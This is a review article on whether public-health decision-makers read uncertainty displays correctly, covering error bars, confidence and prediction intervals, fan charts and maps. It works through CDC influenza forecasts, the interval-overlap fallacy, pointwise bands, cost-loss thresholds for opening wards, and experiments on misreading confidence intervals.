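# Do decision-makers read uncertainty displays correctly? Error bars, intervals, fan charts and maps in public health

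## What officials are shown in an outbreak, and what counts as reading it correctly

An uncertainty display is a chart or map that shows an estimate or forecast and indicates how far off it may be. Throughout an outbreak, health agencies produce displays such as error bars around an estimated infection rate, shaded bands around a forecast of hospital admissions, and maps with hatching over districts that have little data. Officials and ministers use them when deciding how many beds to open, which operations to postpone or whether to close schools. Many of these readers have no training in statistics, and few studies have tested how they read the displays.

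### One forecast, from model to decision

In mid-November 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US national public health agency, forecast that hospitals would report between 8,300 and 34,400 new influenza admissions for the week ending 28 November. The range comes from CDC's web page *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026), where an interactive chart shows past weekly admissions followed by a central forecast inside coloured bands. CDC produced this forecast, known as an ensemble, by combining 46 forecasts from 36 modelling groups, most of them at universities. CDC also put the forecast into a sentence, which described 8,300 to 34,400 admissions as "likely" without giving a probability. Someone who reads only that sentence cannot tell whether the chance of a figure outside the range is 5% or 50%.

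Forecasts like this one pass from the web page into briefings. *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* (Lutz, Huynh and colleagues, 2019) reported that CDC staff at that time used the forecasts in weekly summaries for the agency's leadership, in talking points for partner organisations and in messages to the public, while state and local officials received them by email and discussed them on monthly calls. It is harder to trace how the briefings affected decisions. Lutz and colleagues listed decisions that forecasts could guide, such as hospital staffing and school closures in a pandemic, but had no figures on what recipients did with the forecasts. The link is clearer in England, where a model's regular outputs informed regional resource planning and the scheduling of children's elective surgery during the first wave of COVID-19, according to *Real-time nowcasting and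 forecasting of COVID-19 dynamics in England*.

The outcome fell inside the American forecast's range. Hospitals reported 17,955 admissions for the week, according to Endemicity's *Influenza* (2026), a website that relays the official counts. That was 75% more than three weeks earlier, so the starting level was about 10,300. Relative to that level, the range ran from a fall of a fifth to more than a tripling. A hospital planner would prepare quite differently for the two ends.

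### Bars, bands and maps in one example

An example shows how the common displays differ. Suppose a country has a thousand hospitals of similar size, and its health agency asks 25 randomly chosen ones how many influenza patients they admitted last week. The average answer is 40. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the hospitals differ from one another, is 20.

An average across 25 hospitals varies less from sample to sample than a single hospital's figure does. Its standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size, here 20/√25 = 4. A standard error bar extends one standard error on either side of the estimate, from 36 to 44. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side, from 32 to 48. The two look the same on a chart except that the confidence interval is about twice as long, so readers can't tell which one they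 are seeing unless it is labelled in the caption.

The "95%" describes how often the method captures the true national average. If the agency repeatedly drew fresh samples of 25 hospitals and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain that average. For standard error bars, the share would be about 68%. Most people would prefer to be told that the average lies between these two numbers with 95% probability, which is what a credible interval means. To compute one, the agency needs a prior, which describes what it believed before the survey. With a prior that favours no value over another, the credible interval here is also 32 to 48. But if past seasons had led the agency to expect 30, with a standard deviation of 4, the prior and the survey would be equally precise. The combined estimate would then be 35, halfway between them, and the 95% credible interval would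 run from about 29 to 41.

All these ranges are for the national average, whereas a prediction interval is for a new observation, such as a twenty-sixth hospital's answer. It accounts for both the error in the average and the differences between hospitals, so its half-width is 1.96 × √(20² + 4²), or about 40, and it runs from 0 to 80. Asking more hospitals would narrow the confidence interval but leave the prediction interval almost as wide.

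The bands around a forecast of next week's admissions are also prediction intervals, and one can check them by measuring coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside intervals of a stated level. Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, found that the 90% intervals in the UK Health Security Agency's 14-day admission forecasts contained close to 90% of outcomes, while the 50% intervals often contained more than half. Coverage tends to be worse further ahead. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports this pattern for the 95% intervals of most models in FluSight, CDC's forecasting programme.

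Practitioners do not use the terms for intervals consistently. *Supporting COVID-19 policy-making with a predictive epidemiological multi-model warning system* includes a briefing template whose readers included a health minister's office and regional crisis units. The template gives forecasts of cases and occupied beds with 68% and 95% "confidence intervals", which are prediction intervals by the definition above. It also carries a short written appraisal by the researchers, who answer questions too, and this may matter more than the label. An official who uses both English and American charts may see similar shading for 50%, 90% or 95% intervals.

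A fan chart shows several prediction intervals, one inside another, for each future date. Suppose the national average in the example changes by chance from week to week, with a standard deviation of about 20% and no tendency to rise or fall. One week ahead, the inner 50% band runs from 35 to 46 and the outer 95% band from 27 to 59. Four weeks ahead, the bands widen to 31–52 and 18–88, which gives the chart its fan shape.

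A trajectory plot uses the same simulations but draws a sample of them as complete lines. One line might go from 40 to 52, 61 and 49, another from 40 to 33, 35 and 28. In *Communicating uncertainty in epidemic models*, McCabe, Kont and colleagues (2021) simulated the demand for intensive-care beds under two policies. In one, the government brought in restrictions on scheduled dates; in the other, it brought them in whenever the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care reached a trigger. When the results were drawn as a median with 50% and 95% credible bands, the medians for the two policies looked very similar, but the individual curves looked much less alike. Under the trigger policy, the height and date of the first peak varied widely between simulations, and much of that variation disappears when the modeller computes the band separately for each date.

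Maps have less room to show a range. A choropleth map colours each area by its value. *Visualization for epidemiological modelling* (Dykes, Abdul-Rahman and colleagues, 2022) lists it among the well-known types of graphic in epidemic modelling. Suppose two regions in the example both average 40 admissions per hospital, but one average is based on 25 hospitals and the other on four. With the same spread between hospitals, the second region has a wider 95% interval, 20 to 60, yet both regions get the same colour. Some mapmakers therefore hatch, fade or blur areas where the estimate is weak. The reader then has to judge both the value in each area and how far to trust it.

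### Where the uncertainty comes from, and how much of it a band contains

Sampling error, the only kind of error in the hospital survey, is often a small part of the uncertainty in an outbreak. The fan above left it out by starting from exactly 40. Including it would widen the one-week range only from 27–59 to about 26–62.

Reporting delay can matter more. American hospitals must report their influenza admissions every week, so in principle CDC has a full count rather than a sample. But when CDC made its November forecast, fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported complete data for the latest week, both nationally and in 30 states. Delay also affects which week a forecast covers. In the earlier CDC forecasts that Lutz and colleagues describe, figures for week 50 came out in week 51 and forecasters used them in week 52, so a forecast "one week ahead" was about the week before it was made. Schienle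 (2026) reports in *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* that every indicator in the German system was later revised, so the models had to estimate the present, which modellers call nowcasting, before they could forecast. English admission counts changed far less, by 4% on average for influenza, but Kennedy and colleagues note that a planned break in forecasting over Christmas 2024, at the peak of the influenza wave, left users to make decisions with older forecasts.

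Uncertainty also comes from chance and from unknown parameters of the disease, such as how easily it spreads. McCabe and colleagues ran three versions of one epidemic model, with ten simulations each. The first varied the parameters without chance events, the second fixed the parameters and allowed chance events, and the third varied the parameters with chance events included. The curves spread out much more in the third version than in either of the others.

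A band from a single model usually reflects uncertainty about parameters and chance, but assumes that the modeller's chosen structure is right. If the structure is wrong, the band can be narrow and in the wrong place. Manley, Bayley and colleagues (2024), in *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions*, compared the models that advised the British government on COVID-19 in England and found that the models whose intervals were consistently the narrowest also had the lowest coverage. Officials reading these displays correctly would therefore not take a narrow band as a sign of a good model.

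When models are combined, the band reflects some of this disagreement, but not mistakes that all the models share. In 2022, admissions in England rose and fell in a cycle of roughly ten weeks, which none of the models in the English ensemble picked up. In the United States, CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) reports that neither the 50% nor the 95% intervals of the national ensemble predicted the rise in admissions in late December 2025 or the fall in mid-January.

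Uncertainty bands most often leave out what people and governments will do next. New restrictions, a school holiday or a change in how many people seek a test can change the trend, and few models assign a probability to any of them. *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions*, a study of local forecasts in England, found that perfect knowledge of future cases would improve forecasts of admissions, but that using real-time case forecasts could make them worse than a simple trend. Cases were hard to forecast partly because local restrictions were changing.

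### Forecasts and scenario projections

Modellers often make assumptions about future policy. Lutz and colleagues define a forecast as a quantitative, probabilistic statement about something unobserved, conditional on data already observed. A scenario projection is also conditional on assumptions about the future that may not hold. The English figures that Manley and colleagues examined were projections in this sense. Each week, the modelling teams projected admissions, occupied beds and deaths four to six weeks ahead, assuming that only population immunity would change, to show policymakers where existing policy was leading.

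A forecast and a projection can look identical, with a central line, a shaded band and dates along the bottom, but a miss means something different for each. If admissions fall outside a forecast's band too often, the forecast was overconfident. If a minister sees an alarming projection and imposes restrictions, and admissions then stay below the band, the projection may still have been right about what would have happened without them. Manley and colleagues scored their projections against outcomes. They acknowledged that this departed from the projections' original purpose, but argued that it was justified because England had almost no legal restrictions in the period they studied.

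### Four tests of correct reading

"Reading the chart correctly" can mean at least four different things, and studies of uncertainty displays do not all test the same one.

The simplest reading task is finding a value. A reader asked for the upper end of CDC's range for the week ending 28 November should answer 34,400.

To infer a probability from a range, the reader needs to know the range's level and how the remaining probability is split between the two ends. If 34,400 admissions was the upper limit of a 95% interval with equal tails, the probability that admissions were higher is 2.5%, half of the remaining 5%. The reader should also understand that a value near the edge of the range is less likely than one near the middle. The UK Health Security Agency calculates some probabilities for its users. It counts a rise of at least 20% over two weeks as an increase, and if 350 of 500 simulated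 outcomes meet that definition, it reports a 70% probability of increase.

Revising a belief correctly means changing it by the right amount. The agency in the survey example expected 30, observed 40 and moved to 35, because its expectation and the survey were equally precise. If the survey's standard error had been 8 instead of 4, the agency should have moved only to 32. An official who settles on 35 in both cases may have read every number on the chart correctly but ignored the error bar.

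An official choosing an action must also weigh the harm of being wrong, which the chart does not show. In *How decision makers can use quantitative approaches to guide outbreak responses*, Morgan (2019) of the World Health Organization explains that underestimating the supplies needed may lead to deaths, while overestimating them may leave another outbreak short. How likely a surge must be before an official should act depends on how those two harms compare.

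A reader who passes one test may fail another. McCabe and colleagues found that with 1,500 intensive-care beds, demand exceeded capacity in 50% of simulations under the scheduled policy and 70% under the trigger policy. A minister could understand both percentages and still choose badly, because the shortages under the trigger policy were expected to be shorter. Conversely, a hospital manager who mistakes the top of a band for the expected number may open an extra ward, which is the right decision if turning patients away is much worse than leaving beds empty. Values and probabilities are easier to mark because an experimenter can check them against the data behind the chart. Marking a revised belief requires knowing what the reader thought beforehand, and marking a choice requires a measure of how bad each mistake would be.

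What counts as a correct reading also depends on the reader. Modellers make the displays, advisers put them into words, and officials and ministers act on the words, the chart or both. All three groups are decision-makers, meaning people who choose public-health action or directly advise on it. Members of the public are lay readers, and the only action they take may be getting vaccinated. Kennedy and colleagues count politicians, public health officials and hospital managers among the users of the English forecasts, and found that these users did not agree on what mattered most. A manager with a fixed number of beds may need the local count, while a national policymaker may only want to know whether the epidemic is growing. Readers may also see different charts. During the COVID-19 epidemic in England, the public got the combined projection, while policymakers also had the individual models'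 projections and discussed them with the modellers in weekly meetings.

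## What the displays encode, and the errors they invite

Experimenters have to work out the correct answer before they can score a reading as right or wrong. Sometimes that takes arithmetic, and the answer differs from what readers would conclude from a glance at the chart. This happens when readers compare two estimates, follow an epidemic's course through an uncertainty band, or decide whether a forecast is bad enough to act on.

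### Two estimates with overlapping bars

Suppose the health agency from the hospital example surveys 25 hospitals in each of two regions. The northern hospitals average 40 admissions and the southern ones 53, each with a standard error of 4. The 95% confidence intervals run from 32 to 48 and from 45 to 61. These intervals overlap, so a reader might conclude that the difference between the regions is not statistically significant.

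That conclusion is wrong. For the true averages to be equal, the northern estimate would have to be too low and the southern one too high, by a combined 13. Large errors in opposite directions rarely coincide, so the standard error of the difference is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7, rather than 4 + 4 = 8. The 95% interval for the difference is therefore 13 ± 11, or 2 to 24, which excludes zero. If the regions had the same average, a difference of 13 or more in either direction would appear in about 2% of surveys. That share is the p-value, and by convention researchers call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%.

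The same calculation applies to any two independent estimates with the same standard error, s. The standard error of the difference is √2 × s, so a difference is significant once it exceeds 1.96 × √2 × s, or 2.77s. But each interval extends 1.96s from its estimate, so the two overlap until the estimates are 3.92s apart.

| Distance between estimates | In the example | 95% intervals | Standard error bars | p-value |
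|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s | 8 | overlap | just touch | 0.16 |
| 2.77s | 11 | overlap | gap | 0.05 |
| 3.25s | 13 | overlap | gap | 0.02 |
| 3.92s | 16 | just touch | gap | 0.006 |

A reader who waits for a gap between 95% intervals therefore applies a far stricter test than the usual one. If the true difference between the regions were 13, the usual test would detect it in 63% of surveys and the gap rule in only 32%. The same rule is too lenient for bars that show one standard error, where it would falsely find a difference in about 16% of comparisons between identical regions.

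The gap rule is less misleading when one estimate is much less precise than the other. If the agency had sampled only four southern hospitals, the southern standard error would be 10. A difference above 21 would be significant, but the intervals would overlap until the difference reached 27. The rule is most misleading when the estimates are not independent, which is common in outbreaks because the same hospitals report every week. Suppose the two weekly averages from the same 25 hospitals have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the change is then only 2.5, so a rise from 40 to 45 is just significant even though the intervals, 32–48 and 37–53, share most of their length. The chart does not show the correlation, so even a trained reader cannot tell from the bars that the rise is significant.

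Some health publications teach readers to compare two estimates by checking whether their intervals overlap. *Results from the first Kuwait National Bariatric Surgery Report* explains in its notes on the graphs that two rates differ if their intervals do not overlap, and that no such claim can be made if they do. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, on household surveys of maternal and child health, gives the correct version of the rule: a gap between two 95% intervals implies a p-value below 5%, but an overlap does not imply a p-value above 5%.

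One remedy is to shorten the bars. For two intervals to touch exactly when the p-value is 5%, each must extend half of 2.77s, about 1.39s, on either side, which makes it an 83% interval. Simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values* gave almost the same answer, 84%. *Visual tests using several safe confidence intervals* (2025) proposes intervals for which checking overlap is a valid test. But an 84% interval misses the true average of a single region 16% of the time, and a reader used to 95% intervals will think the estimate is more precise than it is. An agency may do better by plotting the difference between two regions with its own interval. Even then, ten regions make 45 pairs, and if all ten were alike, about two pairs would still differ significantly by chance.

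### Weekly bands and whole epidemics

A band over time raises another problem, because the modeller usually computes it separately for each date. Suppose a model produces three equally likely epidemics. In each, patients need 20 beds every week except one, when they need 100. That peak comes in week 4 in the first epidemic, week 6 in the second and week 8 in the third.

In weeks 4, 6 and 8, a different epidemic is at 100 while the other two are at 20, so the median is 20. In every other week, all three are at 20. The median line is therefore flat at 20, although every epidemic peaks at 100. The mean is little better, with three peaks of about 47, a value that no epidemic has in any week.

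Adding a band may not help. If the peak were equally likely to fall in any of ten weeks, only one epidemic in ten would be at 100 in a given week. The 25th and 75th percentiles would both be 20, so the 50% band would shrink to the same flat line.

Real models produce milder versions of this. Tomo, Tamano and Yoneoka (2026), in *Estimating Consensus Epidemic Trajectories via a Constrained Power Fréchet Mean*, simulated epidemics with parameter estimates from early COVID-19 studies. The weekly means and medians had flattened or multiple peaks, and neither line followed a course that the model's equations allow. McCabe and colleagues, who met the problem in their work on intensive-care demand, warn that weekly summaries can drastically underestimate the typical peak. In their experience, the problem is worst when growing immunity strongly affects transmission or when governments impose restrictions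 at a trigger level, because the simulated peaks then fall on very different dates.

Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues (2020), in *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles*, show that the usual date-by-date summaries systematically hide critical information about an epidemic, including how extreme it may become. In the ten-week example, all of the epidemics peak above the 50% band, though a reader might expect only a quarter of them to.

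Juul and colleagues use an alternative, the curve box plot. The modeller ranks complete curves by how central they are among the others, then shades the area that the most central ones cover. In the ten-week example, the area covered by any five curves reaches 100, so the plot preserves the height of the peak. But if those five peaks fall in consecutive weeks, the top of the shaded area is a plateau five weeks long, which a hospital manager could misread as five weeks of extreme demand. Tomo and colleagues instead shift the curves in time until they line up, then look for the single curve closest to all of them that still satisfies the main equations. The result has one clear peak but, as a single line, shows no uncertainty.

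McCabe and colleagues doubt that such methods always suit non-technical readers. They prefer to plot the quantities a decision depends on, such as the height and date of each simulated peak, or the first day demand exceeds capacity. Under their trigger policy, these plots showed that officials might need to plan how quickly they could get extra beds as well as how many. But they were arguing from their experience as modellers and did not test the charts on readers.

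Weekly summaries leave out how the weeks are related, and even a careful reader cannot recover that from them. In the example of the three epidemics, a hospital with 60 beds runs out in all three, so the probability of a shortage is 100%. If instead one epidemic had all three peaks, in weeks 4, 6 and 8, and the other two had none, one epidemic in three would still be at 100 in each of those weeks. The median and every band would be unchanged, but the probability of a shortage would be 33%. In *Foundation Model Forecasts*, Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) prove that, in general, separate forecasts for each date cannot determine the probability of an event that depends on the whole path unless the forecaster adds assumptions about how the dates are related.

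This affects what forecasting programmes can tell officials. The American COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts from many teams, each of which submitted 23 percentiles for each week. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, acknowledge that separate weekly forecasts often reflect peak demand poorly. But the format takes little storage, is easy to score and works with models that do not simulate complete epidemics.

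The European COVID-19 Scenario Hub switched to collecting complete simulated curves in mid-2022. Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs*, examined 5,920 of these curves from five teams, covering Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain. In 10% of the curves, the cumulative total exceeded the previous year's. The researchers could not have estimated this percentage, or the size and timing of peaks, from weekly percentiles. Taking the median of the teams' percentiles, a common way to combine models, gave much narrower bands than pooling the curves, and lost the high autumn and winter incidence that some curves showed for Spain.

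### Why a 90% band does not hold 90% of epidemics

Readers can misunderstand coverage even when a band is perfectly calibrated. A 90% band computed week by week should miss an average of 0.8 outcomes over eight weeks, so a single miss in that time gives an official little reason to distrust the forecaster.

If a band has a 90% chance of holding each week's outcome, the chance that it holds all eight is lower. If the errors in different weeks were independent, it would be 0.9⁸, or 43%. If the errors moved together so closely that the band held either all eight outcomes or none, it would be 90%. Epidemic forecasts usually fall between the two, because a forecaster who misjudges the growth rate one week will tend to miss in the same direction the next.

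*Calibrated Horizon-Weighted Local Projection Designs for Markov Switchbacks* (2026), a statistical paper on experiments that switch a treatment on and off, reports that 95% bands over eight time steps contained the whole curve only 63–68% of the time under common assumptions about how the errors are related. Widening the bands from 1.96 standard errors to about 2.75 raised this to 95%.

*Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) describes how to set the width of an uncertainty band around a curve of the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. The modeller simulates many plausible error curves, finds the largest error on any date in each, measured in standard errors, and picks the multiple that only 5% of these largest errors exceed. A band extending that many standard errors on either side of the estimate should contain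 the whole true curve 95% of the time. This is wider than necessary for a manager who only wants to staff next Tuesday's shift, so an agency has to choose whether its band is meant to cover the whole curve or a single date, and label it accordingly.

Drawing sample curves does not remove the problem if readers look at their outer edges. Petek, Nabergoj and Štrumbelj (2025), in *A General Approach to Visualizing Uncertainty in Statistical Graphics*, show that the area between the highest and lowest of n sampled curves has an (n − 1)/(n + 1) chance of containing the outcome on any given date. With 19 curves, the outcome is equally likely to fall in any of 20 positions, and 18 of those are between curves. The outline of the plot is therefore an ordinary 90% pointwise band. With ten curves, it is an 82% band. Readers can still see how high single epidemics go if they follow one curve at a time.

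### When a forecast justifies opening a ward

Suppose opening a surge ward costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 5 units if demand exceeds capacity. If the probability of demand exceeding capacity is p, the expected loss without the ward is 5p. Opening the ward is worthwhile when 5p is greater than 1, so when p is above 0.2.

On the chart, this rule corresponds to the 80th percentile of the forecast, which lies above capacity if demand has more than a 20% chance of exceeding capacity. More generally, if the ward costs C and prevents a loss of L, the official should open it when p, the probability that demand exceeds capacity, is greater than C/L. The percentile to compare with capacity is then 100 × (1 − C/L).

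Take a hospital whose forecast matches the earlier fan chart, with a median of 40 admissions in every future week.

| Weeks ahead | Capacity | Median | 80th percentile | Chance of exceeding capacity | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 40 | 47 | 28% | open |
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 47 | 13% | do not open |
| 4 | 50 | 40 | 56 | 29% | open |

An official who compared only the median with capacity would never open the ward. With a capacity of 45, the official would accept an expected loss of 1.4 to avoid a cost of 1. With a capacity of 50, the right choice changes between one week and four weeks ahead because the width of the band changes, even though the median and the capacity stay the same. Comparing the median with capacity gives the right answer in general only when the loss is exactly twice the cost, since the threshold for opening the ward is then 50%.

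Planning for the top of the 95% band is a mistake in the other direction. It means acting whenever the probability exceeds 2.5%, which makes sense only if the loss is at least 40 times the cost of acting. With the cost and loss used here, an official who opened the ward, given a capacity of 50 and a one-week forecast, would spend 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.7.

Suppose the ward should open if the chance of exceeding capacity is above 20%. The official then needs the forecast's 80th percentile, which fan charts rarely show. It is the upper edge of a 60% interval, and many charts draw only 50% and 95% bands. If capacity lies inside the 50% band, the chance of exceeding it is at least 25%, so the ward should open. If capacity lies above the 95% band, the chance is below 2.5%, so the ward should stay closed. If capacity lies between the tops of the two bands, the official has to guess or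 ask the modeller for the probability.

The rule also depends on the forecast's uncertainty being accurate. Suppose the true week-to-week variation is 30% rather than the 20% in the model. The chance of exceeding a capacity of 50 next week then rises from 13% to 23%, which crosses the threshold. An official who knows that the model leaves out something relevant, such as a coming school holiday, may be right to open the ward even when the charted probability is below the threshold.

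Losses often grow with the size of a shortage. Suppose each missing bed does four times as much harm as each idle bed. Adding a bed is then worthwhile as long as the chance of needing it is above 20%, which again leads to the 80th percentile, here 47 beds. Forecasters call this unequal weighting of errors the pinball loss. Bracher and colleagues show that the weighted interval score, which they recommend for judging epidemic forecasts, is an average of pinball losses over many percentiles. A model can therefore have the best average score without being the best at the percentile a particular hospital needs.

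To decide whether to open a ward for a whole season, an official needs the probability that demand will exceed capacity at any point in the season, which weekly bands don't provide. In the example with 60 beds, this probability was 100% with three separate peaks and 33% with one bad epidemic out of three. If the ward cost 1 and prevented a loss of 2, the official should open it in the first case but not in the second, even though the fan charts are identical.

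### Whether trust, confidence or caution can stand in for correct reading

Many experiments measure whether readers trust the forecast, how confident they feel, or whether they choose the safer option, rather than whether they answer correctly. *The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation* (Mason, Cook and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, argues that these measures mislead. If trust is the goal, a display that makes people doubt a weak result counts as a failure. The review cites a survey in which some chart makers said they left uncertainty out because it might reduce trust in their conclusions. It also cites a study that advised against blending uncertainty into a display's colours because viewers became less confident in the values they read.

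Caution has a similar problem, because neither more nor less of it is always right. Mason and colleagues point out that some researchers want uncertainty displays to make people more risk-averse, while others judge decisions against those of a rational agent, which in effect means wanting less risk aversion. In the ward example, an official who always opens the ward looks cautious, but that decision is right when the chance of a shortage is 28% and wrong when it is 13%.

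In their review, Mason and colleagues are nearly as critical of the most common measure, which is whether readers can extract a value and its uncertainty. They think an uncertainty display should instead make well-supported patterns easy to see and hide those that noise could explain. A map that blends colours where estimates are weak makes individual values harder to read, so it scores badly on a test of reading values even when it works as intended. Mason and colleagues favour tasks in which participants look for a pattern that the noise may obscure.

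This standard suits a scientist who wants to avoid false discoveries better than it suits an official in an outbreak, who may need to act on an unlikely surge. With a capacity of 45, a shortage has a 28% chance, and a display that faded it out as unproven would lead to the wrong choice. Mason and colleagues accept that displaying a probability directly can be useful for decisions, though they would not count it as an uncertainty visualisation by their definition. If an official needs to know whether p is above 0.2, it is reasonable to test whether they read p correctly.

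There is still a case for measuring trust and confidence as outcomes in their own right. A minister who distrusts a forecast may ignore it, even if he or she reads the chart correctly. Trust should therefore depend on the quality of the forecast. Suppose readers of one chart rate their trust at 8 out of 10 for good and bad forecasts alike, while readers of another give 8 to the good forecasts and 4 to the bad ones. The second chart is better, although its average trust rating is lower. Confidence is likewise informative when it matches accuracy, as when people who say they are 80% sure are right 80% of the time. If they are right only half the time, their overconfidence is a warning sign.

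Caution is harder to judge, because participants who don't know how serious a mistake would be will make their own estimates, and a choice that looks like a misreading may only reflect different priorities. The wording of a question can also determine who answers it correctly. Mason and colleagues describe two experiments about hurricanes and oil rigs. To answer correctly, participants had to assume in one experiment that a rig more likely to be hit would not suffer more damage, and in the other that it would.

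## Experiments on error bars and single intervals

### Researchers comparing two averages

Researchers who publish results with error bars have more practice reading them than most officials do. Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005), in *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, asked researchers who had published in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medical journals to adjust a figure on a website until they judged the difference between two averages just large enough to be statistically significant. Of those who responded, 473 gave usable answers.

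R-bloggers' *How to tell when error bars correspond to a significant p-value* (2012) reports that respondents set the averages too far apart when the bars were 95% confidence intervals, with an average placement equivalent to a p-value of 0.009. When the bars were standard errors, they set the averages too close together, at 0.109. Researchers in medicine did no better than those in the other two fields.

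In the hospital example, where the standard errors are 4, a difference between two regions becomes significant at 11. The researchers' average placements correspond to a difference of about 15 with confidence intervals, which would just touch at 16, and about 9 with standard error bars, which would just touch at 8. In both cases, the researchers seem to have judged significance by whether the bars overlapped, a rule that is too strict for confidence intervals and too lenient for standard error bars.

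The confusion extends to the literature on the subject. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret statistical results. It lists as a common misconception the belief that two estimates differ significantly if their intervals do not overlap. That belief is correct for 95% intervals around independent estimates. The mistake is to believe that overlapping intervals rule out a significant difference.

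Researchers also expect too much agreement between one survey and the next. Lytsy and colleagues describe a 2004 study of 263 published authors, who tended to believe that about 95% of repeat averages would fall inside the original 95% confidence interval. The true figure is about 83%, because the repeat survey has its own sampling error. If the health agency surveyed another 25 hospitals and nothing had changed, the new average would fall outside the old interval of 32 to 48 about one time in six. An official who expected this one time in twenty would be too quick to conclude that the epidemic had changed.

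### What researchers think a confidence interval means

In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014) tested whether people understand what a confidence interval means. They surveyed 120 psychology researchers at three Dutch universities, 34 master's students and 442 first-year students who had not yet studied statistical inference. Participants read that a fictitious professor had reported a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for an average, and marked six statements about it as true or false. Hoekstra and colleagues count all six as false, because a confidence level describes how often the method produces an interval that contains the true value and gives no probability for one particular interval.

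| Statement, in shortened form | First-year students who accepted it | Researchers who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| The true average is above 0 with at least 95% probability | 51% | 38% |
| The probability that it equals 0 is below 5% | 55% | 47% |
| The hypothesis that it equals 0 is likely to be wrong | 73% | 86% |
| It lies between 0.1 and 0.4 with 95% probability | 58% | 59% |
| We can be 95% confident that it lies between 0.1 and 0.4 | 49% | 55% |
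| In repeated experiments, it would fall between 0.1 and 0.4 95% of the time | 66% | 58% |

On average, researchers accepted 3.45 of the six statements and first-year students accepted 3.51, while someone who tossed a coin for each answer would accept three. Three of the 118 researchers in the analysis rejected all six. Researchers who rated their own statistical experience more highly did no better.

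Miller and Ulrich objected that participants might have understood the statements in an unusual but correct way. A person who accepts "95% probability" may mean only that 95% of intervals computed this way contain the true average. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues replied in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2015) that this reading restates the definition of a confidence interval and implies nothing about where the average lies. They also found no sign in the data that participants understood the statements this way.

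The percentages in the table support the reply. If the average lies between 0.1 and 0.4 with 95% probability, it must be above 0 with at least 95% probability. Yet 59% of researchers accepted the first claim and only 38% accepted the second, so at least 21% accepted the first but rejected the second. It is hard to find a meaning of "probability" that makes both answers right.

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, pointed out that a test with only false statements and no "don't know" option records guesses as misconceptions. They repeated the test with students in Madrid, added two statements they considered correct, and let master's students mark the answers they would rather have left blank. According to The Research's *hypothesis testing and confidence interval Misinterpretations among Psychology researchers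 and students*, a self-published review, only 15 of 144 master's students marked none of their eight answers this way. Guessing was therefore common. But students who said their answer was informed were more likely than the others to accept the statement, whether it was true or false, so guessing does not explain all of the errors.

The objection matters more when results are reported, as they often are, as the share of people who make at least one mistake. Lyu and colleagues (2018) used a Chinese translation of the six statements in *P-Value, Confidence Intervals, and Statistical Inference*, and about 90% of their 362 participants accepted at least one. If people had answered by tossing a coin, the figure would have been higher, at 98%.

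Lytsy and colleagues report that in American studies of hospital doctors in training and nursing teachers, between 12% and 46% answered questions about confidence intervals correctly. However, they also found studies with doubtful answer keys. In a study of Greek doctors in training, the answer marked as best was that there is "a 95% likelihood" that the true value lies in the interval, which the Dutch test counted as wrong.

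For an official, this error is often harmless. In the hospital example, the true average lies between 32 and 48 with 95% probability if the agency had no prior expectation, and with about 85% probability if past seasons had led it to expect 30. Few decisions about beds would depend on whether the probability is 95% or 85%, but many would change if the official misjudged whether two regions differ. Hoekstra and colleagues are still right that the two kinds of interval are not interchangeable in principle.

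### Mistaking the average for a limit, and its error for the spread

Some errors come from the shape of the chart. Health agencies often draw an average as a solid column, and readers tend to think that values inside the column are more likely than values equally far above the average. The psychologists Newman and Scholl described this in 2012 as the within-the-bar bias. In the hospital example, where the average is 40 admissions, a hospital with 30 is about as likely as one with 50. A reader with the bias would consider 50 less likely and so underestimate how many hospitals are under pressure.

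Newman and Scholl found that the bias affected decisions as well as judgements of likelihood, in a task where participants imagined running a large tyre company. The usual explanation is that a column, as a closed object, draws attention to its interior. If so, an agency could avoid the problem by drawing the average as a dot, with the interval extending equally above and below it.

Reimann, in *Perception of means in bar charts*, distinguishes this bias from the bar-tip limit error, in which the reader takes the top of the bar for the highest value in the data, as if the chart showed a count. Reimann reports finding the bias but not the limit error, which is far more serious. A hospital manager who made the limit error would think that no hospital had more than 40 admissions, when about half did.

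Readers can make a similar mistake with an interval. Someone who sees a range around tomorrow's maximum temperature may take its ends for the daytime high and the night-time low. Psychologists call it a deterministic construal error when a reader takes a display of uncertainty to show a definite quantity. A reader could make the same error with CDC's forecast of 8,300 to 34,400 influenza admissions, by supposing that some weeks would have 8,300 admissions and others 34,400. That reader would not realize that the forecast might be wrong. A test of reading values would not reveal the error, because the reader could still find both numbers on the chart.

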